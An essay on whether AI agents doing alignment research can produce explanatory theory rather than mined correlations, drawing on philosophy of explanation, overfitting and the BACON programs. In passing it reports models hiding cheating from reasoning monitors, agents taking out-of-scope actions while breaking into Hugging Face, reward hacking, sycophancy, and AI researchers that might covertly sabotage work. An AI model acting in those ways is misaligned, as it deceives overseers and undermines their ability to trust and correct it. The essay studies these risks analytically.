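# Can Automated Alignment Research Produce Explanatory Theory?

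## What automated alignment research is and why it needs theory

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. This is difficult partly because developers don't write a language model's behaviour directly. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the resulting model may also flatter its users, cheat on programming tests or give confident but unsupported answers. Alignment researchers look for such faults, try to train them away, and investigate what inside the model produces them. Much of this work is experimental. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists some typical findings. One group gave a model extra training on insecure computer code and found that it became notably misaligned. Another penalised a model during training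 for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid the model's cheating without removing it.

In automated alignment research, AI agents (programs built on a language model that can run code, search the web and act over many steps) now do part of alignment research by proposing ideas, running experiments and drawing conclusions. They are appealing because they can try far more ideas than a human team can, but anyone who tries enough ideas will find some that fit the data by luck. A mined correlation is a pattern found through such a search, with no account of why it holds or when it would stop holding. A theory is a compact set of general claims about how something works, which researchers can use to predict what would happen in conditions nobody has tried. If developers are going to rely on the agents' results when they build the next AI system, it matters whether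 those results are theories or mined correlations.

### The plan and where it stands

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to automate alignment research, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years and a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Alignment methods at the time relied on people to supervise the model, for instance by rating its answers, and people cannot reliably rate work they cannot follow. So the company proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power.

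The announcement also described how the team planned to check whether such a researcher could be trusted. The team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. A footnote added the demanding requirement that a solution include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, but the idea of automating alignment research survived. Leike went to work on alignment at Anthropic, a rival developer.

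It survived largely because of an argument about pace. If AI labour speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on human labour, safety work falls behind. Carlsmith adds that an AI could match the best human experts at alignment research without being superintelligent, so making it safe should be no harder than making a superintelligence safe, and plausibly much easier.

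In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced new targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the intern target met, meaning that the company has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In 2023 the goal was an automated alignment researcher. The goal is now a general AI researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher" and which OpenAI will otherwise use to make AI more capable.

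OpenAI's research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Little of the agents' output is high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, compared with 23% in March. The company estimated their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

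The trend is similar at Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026 and none in February. Leading a task here means completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Outsiders have limited means of checking these figures. The evaluation group METR examined the company in October, and AP (2026) reported its main finding, that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. All of these figures are for AI research in general, of which alignment is one part.

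Senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also uneasy about where this leads. In a signed statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Anthropic's first automated researchers were AI agents that searched for ways to train a strong model from a weak teacher. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe agents that look for ways to reduce alignment faults. Each agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what the other agents have tried. It searches the web, picks a method for reducing one fault, such as deception, and writes the method up. Then it trains a small model for about half an hour, sends the model to a separate program for scoring, and starts again, for up to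 48 hours. The agents produce far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them.

### A lie detector that learned the wrong thing

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A team wants to detect when a language model is lying. It asks the model 1,000 factual questions and instructs it to answer half of them falsely, so the team knows which answers are lies. An AI agent then builds a detector, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and outputs "lie" or "truth". The agent develops the detector on 800 of the questions, without using the other 200. But every instruction to lie happens to begin with the word "pretend". The detector picks up the trace of that word and gets 99% of the 800 right.

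That score proves little, because a detector could reach it by memorising the 800 answers. This would be overfitting, in which a method fits accidental patterns in the data at hand, so its success does not carry over to new data. The usual guard is a held-out test, which uses data that nobody used to develop or choose the method. The detector also gets 99% of the 200 untouched questions right, so memorising the answers does not explain its score. But the word "pretend" appears throughout the collection, including in those 200 questions, and a held-out test cannot reveal that a method relies on an accidental pattern if the held-out data share that pattern.

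An out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of data from that used in development. For example, the team might use sales conversations in which the model lies to close a deal without being told to. The word "pretend" no longer marks the lies, and the detector's accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance. If accuracy had stayed at 99%, that would have been real but limited evidence that the detector generalizes, because the sales conversations could share some other accidental feature with the original questions. The team can't test every kind of data. With a theory of what happens inside the model when it lies, the team could predict in which new settings the detector should work and in which it should fail.

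The detector's score is also an alignment proxy, a measurable stand-in for alignment, which nobody can measure directly. A score on an honesty benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is another. Proxies tend to become less reliable when models are trained to improve their scores on them. If the team now trains the model until the detector no longer flags it, the model may have become honest, or it may have started to lie without leaving the trace that the detector measures. In the experiment on written reasoning in Carlsmith's list, the cheating continued but was hidden.

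### Why testing may not be enough

Alignment researchers want conclusions about systems more capable than any they have tested, but their evidence comes from weaker ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment because smarter systems work with higher-level concepts and in settings less like their training. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a recent example of training that generalized only partly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they respected a boundary against manipulating people to get in, but they took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

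A good theory would have predicted where the line would fall. Pachocki writes that no satisfactory theory of generalization exists and that one is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. This leaves people hoping that AI will supply the theory they need to judge whether to trust it.

Errors are also more dangerous here than in most research. Carlsmith compares a mistake in AI capabilities research with a mistake in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe to use. When capabilities work goes wrong, a training run fails and the team tries again. A flaw in the safety case might allow a catastrophe, and there may be no second attempt. The most informative experiment would be to give a superintelligence a real chance to seize power and see whether it does, but that is unsafe for the same reason.

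Carlsmith nonetheless doubts that this makes testing inadequate, and there are serious arguments on his side. Even when researchers can't run one experiment, others can give evidence about its result. For example, you can be confident that an acquaintance wouldn't stab you with a kitchen knife even if you have never handed them one. New abilities may bring new problems, but researchers can study each new system as it arrives. The people who built rockets and nuclear reactors also relied little on theory they couldn't check by experiment or mathematics. On this view, a method that keeps working under varied and demanding tests deserves trust, even if no one can explain it. Pachocki's practical position is similar. Without a theory available, he regards the ability to validate alignment techniques by experiment as arguably more important than the techniques themselves.

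The knife example seems weaker than it looks, however, because confidence about the acquaintance rests on more than that person's record. It also rests on a lifetime's knowledge of how people behave and how little a kitchen knife changes their character. Pachocki warns against carrying such expectations over to AI, because machine intelligence comes from a different process and may not generalize as people do. Carlsmith accepts that building a superintelligence safely probably requires deep understanding, though he thinks experiments can supply much of it and humans need not be the ones who have it. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the step in ability. A good test record may well be enough for moving from one model to a slightly better one, but a large jump also requires an explanation of why the record should still apply, and that explanation is already a piece of theory.

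### Judging the work and judging how it came about

People can evaluate an agent's finding by examining the work itself or what produced it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. For a string theory textbook, the first means reading it and trying to follow the claims, and the second means asking about peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. In practice people mix the two. For example, a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent also assumes that the suspect could not have invented it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect, who could more easily invent it.

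The lie detector shows how much the process can matter. Suppose an agent reports a detector that gets 122 of 200 held-out questions right, or 61%. A useless detector that guesses at random would do that well about once in a thousand tries, so the result looks solid. Now suppose the agent tried 500 detectors on those questions and reported the best. If all 500 were useless and guessed independently, the chance that at least one of them would reach 61% is nearly one in two. Nothing in the winning detector gives this away. (Strictly speaking, the 200 questions stopped being a held-out test once the agent used them to choose.)

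AI can strengthen both kinds of evaluation. To evaluate outputs, researchers can split a hard judgement into smaller ones, or have AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith is unsure how far these methods extend, and doubts that a crowd of untrained online workers could assess new string theory however many debates they heard. To evaluate the process, researchers can study how a system generalizes. They might train it on physics problems of difficulty one, test it at difficulty two, and infer how it will do at difficulty three, where they cannot mark the answers. That inference assumes that going from two to three resembles going from one to two, so the worry about untested conditions remains in a smaller form.

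How well people can judge research also depends on its kind. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. The first aims to make some number go up. In the second, "normal science", people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In the third, conceptual research, people can do little except think and argue. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, which he counts as normal science, because researchers can probe a model's behaviour and internals at computer speed. He worries most about the conceptual part, where people have a weak record of telling good work from bad. Explanations belong to normal science, but an agent that climbs a benchmark leaderboard is making a number go up, which it can do very well without explaining anything.

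### Honest error and sabotage

An AI researcher might mislead people unintentionally or deliberately. Carlsmith's examples of failure without a hidden agenda include sycophancy, where the output plays to the evaluator's biases, and reward hacking, where the system games the scoring but has no goal beyond the score. Overfitting also belongs in this category, and even careful human scientists often do it. A scheming AI researcher, which covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, could plant flaws in its work or withhold good ideas.

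Automated research could produce mined correlations instead of theory through honest error, even if every AI researcher were perfectly loyal. The UK AI Security Institute's argument about AI-generated safety assessments also depends on unintentional mistakes that human judgement fails to catch.

Sabotage calls for stricter standards than accidental mistakes do. Ordinary checks are enough for a manager reviewing an employee's code for mistakes, but the manager needs much better ones if the employee may be trying to ruin the company. Carlsmith points out that physics and biology have a good record of weeding out bad work, but have rarely had to cope with active sabotage. Nobody chose an accidental flaw like the word "pretend" to evade the tests, so each new kind of test has some chance of exposing it, whereas a saboteur who knows the tests can choose a flaw that all of them will miss.

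## What makes a result an explanation

The lie detector in the invented example was right 99% of the time on held-out questions, but it explained nothing about lying. A common mistake in science is to build a model to predict as well as possible and then treat it as an account of how the world works. Del Giudice (2024) calls this the Prediction-Explanation Fallacy. Predictive models can be poor explanations because designers often make them unrealistic to prevent overfitting, and others are too complicated for anyone to interpret.

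It is harder to say what an explanation needs besides successful prediction. In the modern debate, which began in 1948, philosophers have mostly defended four answers: an explanation derives the event from laws, shows what would happen if someone intervened, unifies many facts, or describes a mechanism. All four have problems, which matter here because a machine that searches through millions of candidates may well find results that satisfy a definition but aren't the kind of result it was meant to capture.

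### Derivation from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops slightly and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands much more than glass. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explaining this means deducing it from general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat) and particular facts (this is a glass tube of mercury in hot water). The deduction must be valid and require at least one general law, and the premises must be testable and true.

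This makes explanation and prediction the same kind of argument. Someone who already knows that the mercury rose can use the deduction to explain it, and someone who makes the deduction beforehand has a prediction. A system that predicted events from true laws would therefore also explain them.

Counterexamples have persuaded most philosophers that being able to deduce or predict a result isn't enough to explain it. You can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this explains the shadow. But you can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow in the same way, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a good sign of a storm but doesn't explain it, because falling air pressure produces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century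 Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives another example, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, John Jones regularly takes them, and so John Jones doesn't get pregnant. The premises are true and the logic is sound, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't get pregnant.

The flagpole case uses real laws of optics, so a defender of Hempel can't dismiss it by denying that it rests on a law. They could say that about the barometer rule, which fails when somebody breaks the instrument, but Hempel admitted that he couldn't say what separates laws from regularities that merely happen to hold. Salmon argued that an explanation has to cite causes. The shadow doesn't cause the height of the pole, and the pills don't cause Jones's failure to get pregnant.

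### What would change under intervention

That diagnosis needs an account of what causes are. The most influential recent one comes from the philosopher James Woodward. According to Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, an explanation lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. It contains a generalization that connects some variables to the outcome, and this generalization must continue to hold under at least some interventions that would alter the outcome. An intervention changes a variable from outside and affects the outcome only through that variable. Their example is a formula for the height of a particular plant:

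height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + unknown influences

The formula explains something about this plant's height if an extra litre of water would make the plant about a₁ taller, even though the formula is far from a law of nature and may fail for other plants. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose would not count as an intervention on the amount of water, because the hose also damages the plant.

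The old counterexamples fail this test. Pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm, and holding up a board to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the pole. The invented lie detector would have failed too if the team had added the word "pretend" to an honest request, because the detector would have reported a lie.

On this account, an explanation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of interventions. Galileo's law relates an object's fall time to the height it is dropped from, but it fails on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they hold there too and show what Galileo's law depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward also construct a doctored version of Galileo's law with extra terms that equal zero at a few chosen heights. It gives the right answer at those heights and the wrong one in between, and they don't count it as an explanation at all.

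The account's main weakness is that almost anything can be a variable. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that a variable only needs two values. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour. One explanation contrasts 50 with 20, and another contrasts speeds above 30 with speeds below it. Both pass the intervention test. Woodward has proposed refinements to pick out the better description, but Franklin-Hall argues that they either fail to separate the two or favor explanations so general that they are almost empty. The problem seems especially awkward for neural networks, where researchers can intervene on any combination of a huge number of internal quantities, and most combinations don't match any concept people have.

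The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses an older objection that the account is circular because intervening is itself a kind of causing. The objection is fair when applied to a definition of causation, but it matters less to working scientists, who can intervene, for example by watering a plant, without first defining "cause".

### Unification

Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, responded differently to Hempel's difficulties, by treating explanation as fitting facts into a unified system. In a later statement that Hitchcock and Woodward quote, he describes science as "using the same patterns of derivation again and again" to account for many phenomena, as Newton did when he derived both the planets' orbits and the fall of a stone from the same laws. According to Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, Kitcher ranks a system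 higher if it yields more conclusions, uses fewer patterns of argument, and uses stricter patterns. Strictness matters because a pattern that could prove any conclusion would not unify the facts.

This ranking has a loophole. Any pattern that yields conclusions of the form "X is bigger than the moon" can be replaced with "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon", restricted to the same objects as before. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is at least as strict, so the system ranks just as high, but every fact in it now explains itself. Kitcher added a rule to exclude such tricks, but Gijsbers shows that it doesn't exclude this one.

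The flagpole is also a problem here. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, replies that we already explain the sizes of objects by how they came to be that way, so a system that also derived sizes from shadows would be less unified. Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that unification cannot in principle supply the direction of explanation. One reason to agree is that an astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate last year's position of Mars from today's as easily as the reverse. The two calculations are equally unified, but today's position doesn't explain last year's.

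Hitchcock and Woodward have a further objection, which I find the most relevant to automated research. They distinguish how many things a generalization covers from how well it survives interventions. Radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about three degrees above absolute zero everywhere in the universe. This regularity is extremely broad, but slightly different conditions in the early universe would have made it false, and it doesn't show what anything depends on. A correlation that held in a thousand language models could likewise fail if a developer trained the next one differently.

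### Mechanisms

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) start from the kind of explanation that satisfies biologists, which is usually a description of a mechanism. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that drift across the gap between them, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. If a biologist writes this as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for an activity, such as binding, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is.

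Bad descriptions can satisfy this definition too. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, gives three flawed accounts of how a neuron passes on a signal. One cites a slight vibration of the cell membrane that always accompanies the signal but contributes nothing to it. Another divides the neuron into quarters and describes each as changing the state of the next. The third tracks every atom. Mechanists try to exclude such accounts by requiring causal relations, natural parts and the right level of detail, but she argues that they haven't yet explained what makes a part natural or a level of detail right.

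Franklin-Hall raises much the same objection to Woodward and to the mechanists, which is that experiments can settle whether one quantity depends on another but not which quantities to talk about. Biologists inherited the concepts "membrane" and "receptor" from generations of earlier work, and nobody has done comparable work on the insides of language models.

For alignment research, Woodward's account still seems the best of the four. Developers want to know what will happen when they change something, and a neural network is much easier to intervene on than a cell or an economy. But the account only defines what counts as an explanation. Researchers also need evidence that a proposed explanation is correct.

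### Why new data count for more than old

Scientists are usually more impressed when a theory predicts data than when its author built it to fit them. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls the second case accommodation. A theory can predict data that were already known, as long as it wasn't designed to fit them. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but many people still credit him with predicting it because he seemingly didn't use it to construct the theory.

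Some philosophers go further and hold that accommodated data give no support at all. Dellsén shows that this view leads to absurd results. Suppose a theory has a long record of successful predictions, and its author then modifies it to fit one new observation. The modified theory was designed to fit all the data, so on this view it has no support, while the worse theory it replaced has plenty.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests a more plausible reason for preferring predictions. It proposes that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. If a scientist builds a theory on half the data and it then fits the other half, she probably didn't overfit the first half. If she builds it on all the data, we lack that reassurance. But if we know she used a method that controls overfitting, accommodating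 the data is no longer a reason for suspicion.

One such method comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. His criterion gives each model a score:

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

The likelihood is the probability (or, for continuous measurements, the probability density) that the model assigns to the observed data once its parameters have their best-fitting values. A higher score is better. (Statistical software usually multiplies the score by −2, so that lower is better.)

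Suppose six seedlings get 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 cups of water a week and grow 3, 3, 6, 9, 9 and 12 centimetres. Suppose we also know that growth varies around the true curve with normally distributed noise, whose standard deviation is 1 centimetre. The best straight line, growth = 0.4 + 1.89 × cups, misses every point by a little. A fifth-degree polynomial has enough adjustable numbers to pass through all six exactly. With this amount of noise, the log-likelihood is −5.51 minus half the sum of the squared errors.

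| | Straight line | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | 2 | 6 |
| Sum of squared misses | 3.77 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood | −7.40 | −5.51 |
| Akaike score | −9.40 | −11.51 |
| Growth with 7 cups | 13.6 cm | 42 cm |

The polynomial fits better, but the line gets the higher score because the score subtracts one per parameter. Each parameter lets the curve follow some of the noise. On average, this makes the curve fit the old data half a unit better than the true curve does and fresh data half a unit worse, so subtracting one corrects for both.

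The criterion has several limits in this example. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) argue that it performs worse than a rival method on small samples, and here there are only six seedlings. The score also estimates success only on fresh data from the same conditions, which here means more seedlings given one to six cups. It doesn't tell us how well the curve would predict growth at seven cups, let alone thirty, which might drown the seedling. The best reason to reject the polynomial's 42 centimetres is what we already know about plants. John Norton makes the general argument in *Model Selection* that no universal principle favours simplicity, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts.

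Counting parameters is even less reliable for neural networks. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new data. Rejecting every model with too many parameters would rule out many networks that work, so researchers rely mainly on tests with new data.

Dellsén adds a point in favour of accommodation. A scientist could fake data to support a hypothesis she has already proposed, but not one she came up with after the data were collected. This could become important when an AI system proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiment and reports the result. If there is any chance of sabotage, somebody else should collect the data that test its predictions.

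### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard than fitting new data. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. Severity depends on the whole procedure as well as the final score. If the agent tried only the detector that got 122 of 200 questions right, that detector passed a severe test of whether it beats guessing. If the agent picked it as the best of 500, the test was very weak, because luck could easily produce a score that high among so many detectors.

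A test can also be severe for one kind of error but unable to detect another. The held-out questions were a severe test for memorised answers, but they did not test for reliance on the word "pretend".

Bayesian critics such as Colin Howson object that severity doesn't account for how plausible a claim was before the test. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 claims, of which ten are true, and a test passes every true claim and 1% of the false ones. About ten false claims will pass along with the ten true ones, so a claim that passes this apparently severe test has only about a 50% chance of being true. Mayo answers that severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a particular claim, not the probability that the claim is true. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but anyone who has to act on an agent's findings also needs that probability, and to estimate it they need some idea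 of how many of the agent's proposals are true.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that even testable theories can be bad explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. His main example is the Greek myth that winter comes because a bargain forces Persephone to return to the underworld each year and her mother grieves. You could replace the goddess, the bargain or the grief and account for winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, can't be varied so easily. The tilt also implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and if they didn't, astronomers couldn't save the theory by changing a detail.

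The seedling example shows how this differs from good statistical practice. The product (cups − 1)(cups − 2)...(cups − 6) is zero at all six data points, so adding any multiple of it to the polynomial preserves the perfect fit. At seven cups, the product is 720. Adding a tenth of it changes the polynomial's prediction from 42 centimetres to 114, and subtracting a twentieth changes it to 6. Hitchcock and Woodward's doctored version of Galileo's law uses the same trick.

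You can also add the same term to the straight line without changing its fit. Akaike's criterion would penalize the extra parameter and so still favor the plain line, but nothing in the line itself explains why the term should be absent. An account of how roots take up water and how cells use it would explain this, because it would rule out a term that is zero at whole numbers of cups.

Nobody has a good way to measure how well an explanation meets Deutsch's standard. Whether it seems hard to vary depends partly on how hard someone has tried to vary it. AI might help, since researchers could ask one system to look for rival versions of another's explanation that fit the evidence equally well. Finding many would count against the original explanation, but finding none would be encouraging only if the search was good.

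### Must a person understand it?

An AI system might produce a theory that passes all these tests but that no human can follow. The philosopher Henk de Regt would hesitate to call this scientific understanding, because he argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists can explain phenomena only with theories that are intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls faster and more often.

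De Regt's criterion concerns a skill that others can test. You can ask the physicist about a new case and see whether she gets it right. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth, attributing much of that feeling to hindsight and overconfidence, but this objection misses de Regt's main point.

A better reply is that the dependencies a theory describes hold regardless of who can follow the theory. If a machine found a correct million-page theory of how training generalizes, the theory would still correctly imply what each change in training would do. Another AI system might be able to use it as easily as the physicist uses molecules, and de Regt's criterion doesn't seem to require the skilled user to be human. This supports Carlsmith's view that humans need not be the ones who understand.

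I think the reply is right about explanation, but it leaves a practical problem. People who understand a theory can notice when someone applies it to a case it doesn't cover, or when a step in the argument is suspiciously convenient. Without that understanding, they have to rely on test results and on their trust in the system that produced the theory. That may be acceptable for a theory about plants, but much less so when an AI system has written a theory about whether AI systems can be trusted.

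### Five questions for any finding

A finding can do well by some of these standards and badly by others, so a single label of "explanation" or "correlation" would often hide those differences. Asking five separate questions is more useful.

1. Could someone use the result to work out what would change under intervention? The answer should be specific enough for an experiment to contradict it, for example that suppressing a certain internal signal will stop a model from lying.
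2. Did it pass a severe test on data that played no part in choosing it? To answer this, you need to know how many candidates the researchers tried, including the ones they didn't report.
3. Does it hold where conditions differ? Success in new conditions is more convincing if the researchers said in advance where the result should hold and where it should break down.
4. Can someone vary its parts freely without loss? If so, the evidence doesn't favour this version over its rivals, however well it fits.
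5. Who supplied the concepts and the data? If people chose the variables and cleaned up the measurements, they may have done the hardest part of the explaining before the machine started.

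## BACON and programs that find laws in tables of data

BACON was a series of programs that searched tables of measurements for scientific laws. Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Herbert Simon and Jan Zytkow developed it from 1978 and named it after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who hoped to turn discovery into a method that needed little skill. Simon thought that scientific discovery was ordinary problem solving and that a computer should therefore be able to do it. BACON makes a good first case because it is simple enough to run by hand.

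### How BACON works

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three basic rules:

- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity stays nearly the same throughout, propose that it always has that value.

Each new ratio or product becomes another column in the table, and the program applies the rules again. Suppose three planets orbit at distances D of 1, 4 and 9, with periods P of 1, 8 and 27.

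| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P, which falls. D rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets D²/P, which rises. Since D/P falls as D²/P rises, BACON multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. BACON therefore proposes that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

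Later versions handle more variables by changing one at a time. To find Black's law, which gives the final temperature when you mix two liquids, BACON.4 varies the temperature of one liquid and fits a straight line. Then it varies the other temperature, looks for patterns in the slopes and intercepts of those lines, and does the same with the masses. The results also depend on the liquid, so the program gives each liquid a number, which physicists call its specific heat. The numbers are 1 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol.

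Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, compares this step to explaining why opium makes people sleepy by saying it has a "virtus dormitiva", a sleep-inducing power. The comparison seems a little unfair, because BACON gets the numbers by mixing each liquid with water, and the same numbers also work for mixtures with mercury, which the procedure did not guarantee. But Alai is right that the program does not explain what specific heat is.

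BACON rediscovered several laws of physics this way. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) lists the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration, as well as Kepler's.

Langley and Zytkow admit that BACON was poor at working out where a law stops holding. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, increased or decreased a variable until the law failed, then narrowed down the point of failure. In one simulated experiment, it mixed mercury with 30-degree water. The final temperature was 0.624 times the mercury's temperature plus 11.28, and the program found that this held only for mercury between −18 and 142 degrees. At those limits, the formula gives final temperatures of almost exactly 0 and 100, the freezing and boiling points of water. FAHRENHEIT found the limits but did not explain them. Someone who knows that the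 upper limit comes from water boiling could also predict that it would be lower on a mountain.

### Whether scientists work this way

BACON was presented as a model of how scientists actually make discoveries. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, tested part of this claim by giving fourteen people the planets' distances and periods, without saying what the numbers represented, and asking them to find a law. Four found Kepler's third law and a fifth came very close, using search rules similar to BACON's.

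So people can find laws this way, but the subjects, like the program, received two columns that were related by a law. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in deciding which columns to compare.

The historian and philosopher Albrecht Heeffer is much more critical. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that Kepler started from ideas about geometry and musical harmony and then checked them against observations. Kepler left no account of how he reached the third law, so Heeffer is overconfident in ruling out a search through the data. His case is stronger for refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material to another. In 1604 Kepler drew rays of light entering water and assumed that some ratio of lengths in the drawing must be the same at every angle. He tried eleven ratios and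 rejected them all, but missed the correct one, which was also in the drawing.

Heeffer also objects to the data. BACON's developers admitted that they had contrived the distances and periods in the example above to fit Kepler's law exactly. BACON.3 used realistic distances, but it received each planet's angular speed instead of its period. Heeffer complains that Kepler's book contains no table of angular speeds. This objection seems minor, because a planet's speed in degrees per day is just 360 divided by its period in days.

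The data for refraction are harder to defend. In the law of refraction, the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction, measured from the perpendicular to the surface, keep a fixed ratio. The programmers gave BACON.4 the sines instead of the angles, and gave BACON.5 the lengths of triangle sides whose ratio is the sine. Realising that sines matter was most of the discovery, and the programmers had already done it. Three of the sines in the table that Heeffer reprints are greater than 1, which is impossible, so nobody can have measured them.

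Other formulas fit the contrived planets equally well. Heeffer offers this one:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

The quadratic gives periods of exactly 1, 8 and 27. He calls it simpler than Kepler's law and suspects that BACON missed it because the program's rules were set up to find the known answer. But like the polynomial in the seedling example, the quadratic has enough adjustable numbers to match every point, whereas Kepler's law has only one. The quadratic also fails for Mercury, whose distance from the sun is 0.387 times the Earth's. It gives a year of minus nine days, while Kepler's law gives the correct 88 days.

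It can take longer for new data to expose a bad law. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, roughly follow 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Uranus and the dwarf planet Ceres, both discovered later, were close to the distances predicted by this Titius-Bode law. Astronomers then discovered Neptune at a distance of 30, where the law predicted 38.8.

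Kepler's law has better support because Newton derived it from his theory of gravity. Newton's version shows that D³/P² depends on the combined mass of the sun and the planet, which you could not learn from BACON's table. The ratio should therefore be about 0.1% higher for Jupiter than for the Earth, and very different around a heavier star.

Alai also reports the philosopher Donald Gillies's objection that BACON never found a law people didn't already know. Gillies preferred programs such as GOLEM, which in 1991 produced new rules for predicting the local structure of proteins. Alai replies that these rules fail about 20% of the time and may be only correlations.

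### Ptolemy's table of refraction

Heeffer's best example shows what could have happened if BACON's authors had used historical data. In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy published a table of how light bends when it passes from air into water. Scholars relied on it for centuries. If n is the angle in air divided by 10, the angle in water is

r = (33n − n²)/4

At 40 degrees, for example, n is 4 and r is (132 − 16)/4 = 29, as in Ptolemy's table. The last column below uses the sine law with water's modern refractive index of 1.33.

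| Angle in air | Ptolemy | Quadratic | Sine law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8.0° | 8.0° | 7.5° |
| 20° | 15.5° | 15.5° | 14.9° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 22.1° |
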